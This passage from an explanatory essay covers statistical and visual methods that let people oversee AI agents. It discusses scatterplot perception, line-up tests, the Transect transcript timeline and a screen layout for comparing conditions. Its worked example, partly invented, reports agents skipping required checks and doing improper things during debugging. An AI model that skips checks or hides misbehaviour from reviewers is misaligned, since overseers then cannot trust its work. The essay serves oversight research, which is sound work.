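These thresholds are extrapolations, since Harrison and colleagues tested only correlations from 0.3 to 0.8. The ranking is more dependable than the exact numbers. It shows that the choice of chart can greatly affect sensitivity, and that familiar charts can perform poorly. The researchers excluded six of the 18 combinations of chart and direction from the ranking because too many of the results were near chance.

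All of these charts showed two continuous quantities, such as the length of a session and its number of failed commands. A scatterplot is no use for two yes-or-no features, because every session would land on one of four points. For deadlines and misbehaviour, a chart of the two rates is better.

### Expectations change what people read from a chart

People's existing beliefs can bias how they read a chart. In *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See?* (Xiong, Stokes and colleagues, 2022), people estimated the correlations in four scatterplots with axes labelled only "X" and "Y". After a distracting task, they saw the same four plots again, now with labels such as gun ownership and violent crime, or the number of lawyers and annual rainfall. They overestimated the correlation by about 0.1 when they believed the two things were strongly related, and underestimated it by about the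 same amount when they believed them unrelated. A control experiment, in which the second set of labels was just different letters, ruled out repeated viewing as the cause.

The true correlations were 0.4 and 0.6, so an error of 0.1 was too small to hide them. If the error is as large near zero, it could hide a correlation of 0.1 or make it look twice as strong. It would also act as a change of criterion, because reviewers who expect a certain kind of link would see more of them, whether or not they were real.

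Estimates were more accurate with the plain labels, so the first chart a reviewer sees could label the two conditions A and B. The reviewer would learn which is which only after writing down an answer. This can't help a reviewer who recognises the data, which is another reason to show the totals to someone who hasn't read the transcripts.

### Hiding the real chart among shuffled ones

People also see patterns in charts of pure noise. The line-up method, which Andreas Buja and colleagues proposed in 2009, turns this tendency into something measurable. Like a police line-up, it tests whether a witness can pick out the suspect from a row of innocent people. For a chart of how agents behave with and without deadlines, it would work like this:

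1. Draw the chart from the real data.
2. Copy the data and shuffle the labels that show which sessions had a deadline, leaving everything else alone. Any link between deadlines and behaviour in the copy is now due to chance.
3. Repeat this until there are 19 shuffled copies, and draw the same chart from each.
4. Put the real chart in a random position among the 19 others.
5. Ask someone who has never seen the real chart which of the 20 looks most different.

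If deadlines make no difference, the real chart should look no different from the shuffled ones, and the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing it. A correct choice is therefore evidence at the 5% level that deadlines do make a difference. Li, Cook and colleagues (2023) stress in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* that the viewer must not have seen the real chart beforehand, because they could then recognise it.

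Several viewers give stronger evidence than one, though less than multiplying their individual probabilities would suggest. In an example from *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015), 11 of 73 people picked the real chart out of 20, when about four would do so by luck. If their choices were independent, the probability of 11 or more correct picks by luck would be about 0.001, but the published p-value is 0.017. The p-value is probably higher because everyone saw the same 20 charts, so one dull or striking shuffled chart could sway many of them. Giving each viewer a fresh set of shuffled charts would reduce this problem.

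Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2013), in *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models*, compared the method with standard statistical tests on simulated data. Viewers did about as well as the tests overall. They had more power when the effect was large, and did better when contamination in the data broke the standard test's assumptions. A few people outperformed the test even on the hardest charts.

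This is less encouraging for weak signals, because it concerns large effects. Li and colleagues found that standard tests detected small departures from a statistical model that viewers missed. They consider this an advantage of using viewers, since a tiny flaw in a model seldom matters. In oversight it would often be a disadvantage, because a gap too small to see can still affect thousands of users. Li and colleagues also advise against using a line-up where an adequate standard test exists, since a line-up takes more labour. A standard test is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants to compare 6% with 2%.

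A line-up can't make up for missing evidence either. In the 400 sessions of the deadline example, a shuffle produces a link at least as strong as the real one about 5.2% of the time. The chance that at least one of 19 shuffles does so is 64% (1 − 0.948¹⁹), so even a viewer with perfect eyesight would often have no good reason to choose the real chart.

The method is most useful for displays that have no standard test, such as Hodoscope's density map. A team could randomly reassign sessions to groups 19 times, draw a map each time, and ask a colleague to find the real map among the 20. They should shuffle whole sessions rather than individual actions, since actions within a session resemble each other. If the colleague can't pick out the real map, the red regions may well be noise.

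A line-up fixes the criterion, because each viewer can choose only one chart in 20, however eager they are to see patterns. It doesn't raise sensitivity, but it can be used to measure it. Hofmann, Follett and colleagues (2012), in *Graphical Tests for Power Comparison of Competing Designs*, proposed comparing two chart designs by making a line-up of the same data in each and counting how many people find the real chart. An organisation could test its own dashboards this way in an afternoon.

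### From a summary back to the transcript

Tables and charts leave out the details that show whether the labels are right, so a reviewer also needs a quick way back to the text. The UK AI Security Institute released a tool for this, Transect, in October 2026. It turns one long agent run into a report arranged along a timeline, with one position for each output by the agent (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026, *Transect*).

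The timeline has several layers. Some show facts that a program reads directly from the record, such as when a human operator sent a message or how many tokens the agent used. Others show labels from an AI judge, such as "debugging" or "writing up". Each label and event links to its source in the transcript, so a reviewer who doubts a label can check it against that passage. The tool also keeps the judge's instructions and answers.

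The report also shows how consistently each label was assigned. In the published case study, a judge labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times. A grey strip under the labels gets darker as more of the ten possible pairs of answers disagree. If one answer differs from the other four, four of the ten pairs disagree. All five answers matched for about 82% of the outputs. Pilditch and colleagues caution that a judge can give the same wrong answer repeatedly, so a pale strip doesn't guarantee that the label is correct.

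A timeline like this can show that something is missing, which is hard to notice when reading the outputs. The agent in the case study was doing machine-learning research, yet only two of its 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising". But each output could have only one main label, so if an agent did something slightly improper during routine debugging, the output might be labelled only as debugging. Reviewers looking for misbehaviour would need a separate yes-or-no question about it.

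Transect mainly helps people understand a single run. It can export its tables for comparisons between runs, but Pilditch and colleagues say that it does not make up for having too few runs. By default, it analyses only the earliest successful attempt at a task, so a team that wants to know how often an agent misbehaves should also include the failed attempts.

The case study demonstrates Transect on one run of almost 13 million tokens. It doesn't compare reviewers who had the report with reviewers who had only the transcript, so it provides no evidence that people notice more or make fewer mistakes with the tool. The links should make errors easier to check. But they could also sway reviewers, who already know the judge's verdict when they reach a passage through a label.

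### A layout for comparing two conditions

These findings are enough to sketch a display for the commonest question about a weak signal, which is whether a behaviour is more frequent under one condition than another. The invented sample of 1,000 sessions can serve as the data. The first screen would hold a short table with the conditions unnamed:

| | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent skipped the checks | 12 | 16 |
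| Agent did not | 188 | 784 |
| All sessions | 200 | 800 |
| Skipped, per 100 sessions | 6 | 2 |
| 95% confidence interval | 3.5 to 10.2 | 1.2 to 3.2 |

A chart would show the two rates as dots, with bars for their intervals, on a single scale starting at zero. Below the chart, the reviewer would answer one question: was the agent more, less or equally likely to skip the checks in condition A, compared with condition B? The screen would also show the difference, 4 per 100 with an interval of roughly 1 to 8, and the number of other comparisons the team had tried. The reviewer would learn that A means slow checks and B means quick ones only after answering.

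If the behaviour varies by degree, such as how far a report oversells the work, a scatterplot could replace the dots. Each condition should then have its own plot. Omae and Saiki (2024), in *Correlations are estimated with bias in a 2-class scatterplot*, cite earlier findings that people need a larger difference to tell correlations apart when points of two colours overlap in one plot.

The second screen would look for other explanations, and a real comparison shows why it is needed. When Transluce ran two OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 11.4 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) traced the gap to time limits that the instructions never mentioned. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of its attempts and the older one in 29%. On tasks where neither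 ran out of time, the newer model scored 7 points higher. That figure may overstate its advantage, since leaving out the other tasks removes those on which it was slowest, but a reader who saw only the totals would have drawn the wrong conclusion about why it scored lower.

For the skipped checks, the obvious alternative is that one developer's projects account for the difference. Suppose the breakdown looked like this:

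| | Slow checks | Quick checks |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest developer | 9 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Everyone else | 3 of 100 | 8 of 700 |

The 4-point gap shrinks to 1 point for the busiest developer and about 2 for everyone else, and either difference could easily be chance. The agent skips more checks on the busiest developer's projects, whether the checks are fast or slow, and half of all the slow checks happen to be in those projects. Most people would have concluded from the first screen that slow checks were the cause.

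The third screen would link to a few transcripts drawn at random from each of the four cells, including sessions where the agent behaved well, and to the passages where it ran or skipped the checks. It would hide the judge's label until the reader had recorded their own. If readers found, for instance, that the agent had usually asked permission before skipping a slow check, the label would be wrong more often in one column than in the other, and the team would have to correct the counts before showing anyone the first screen again.
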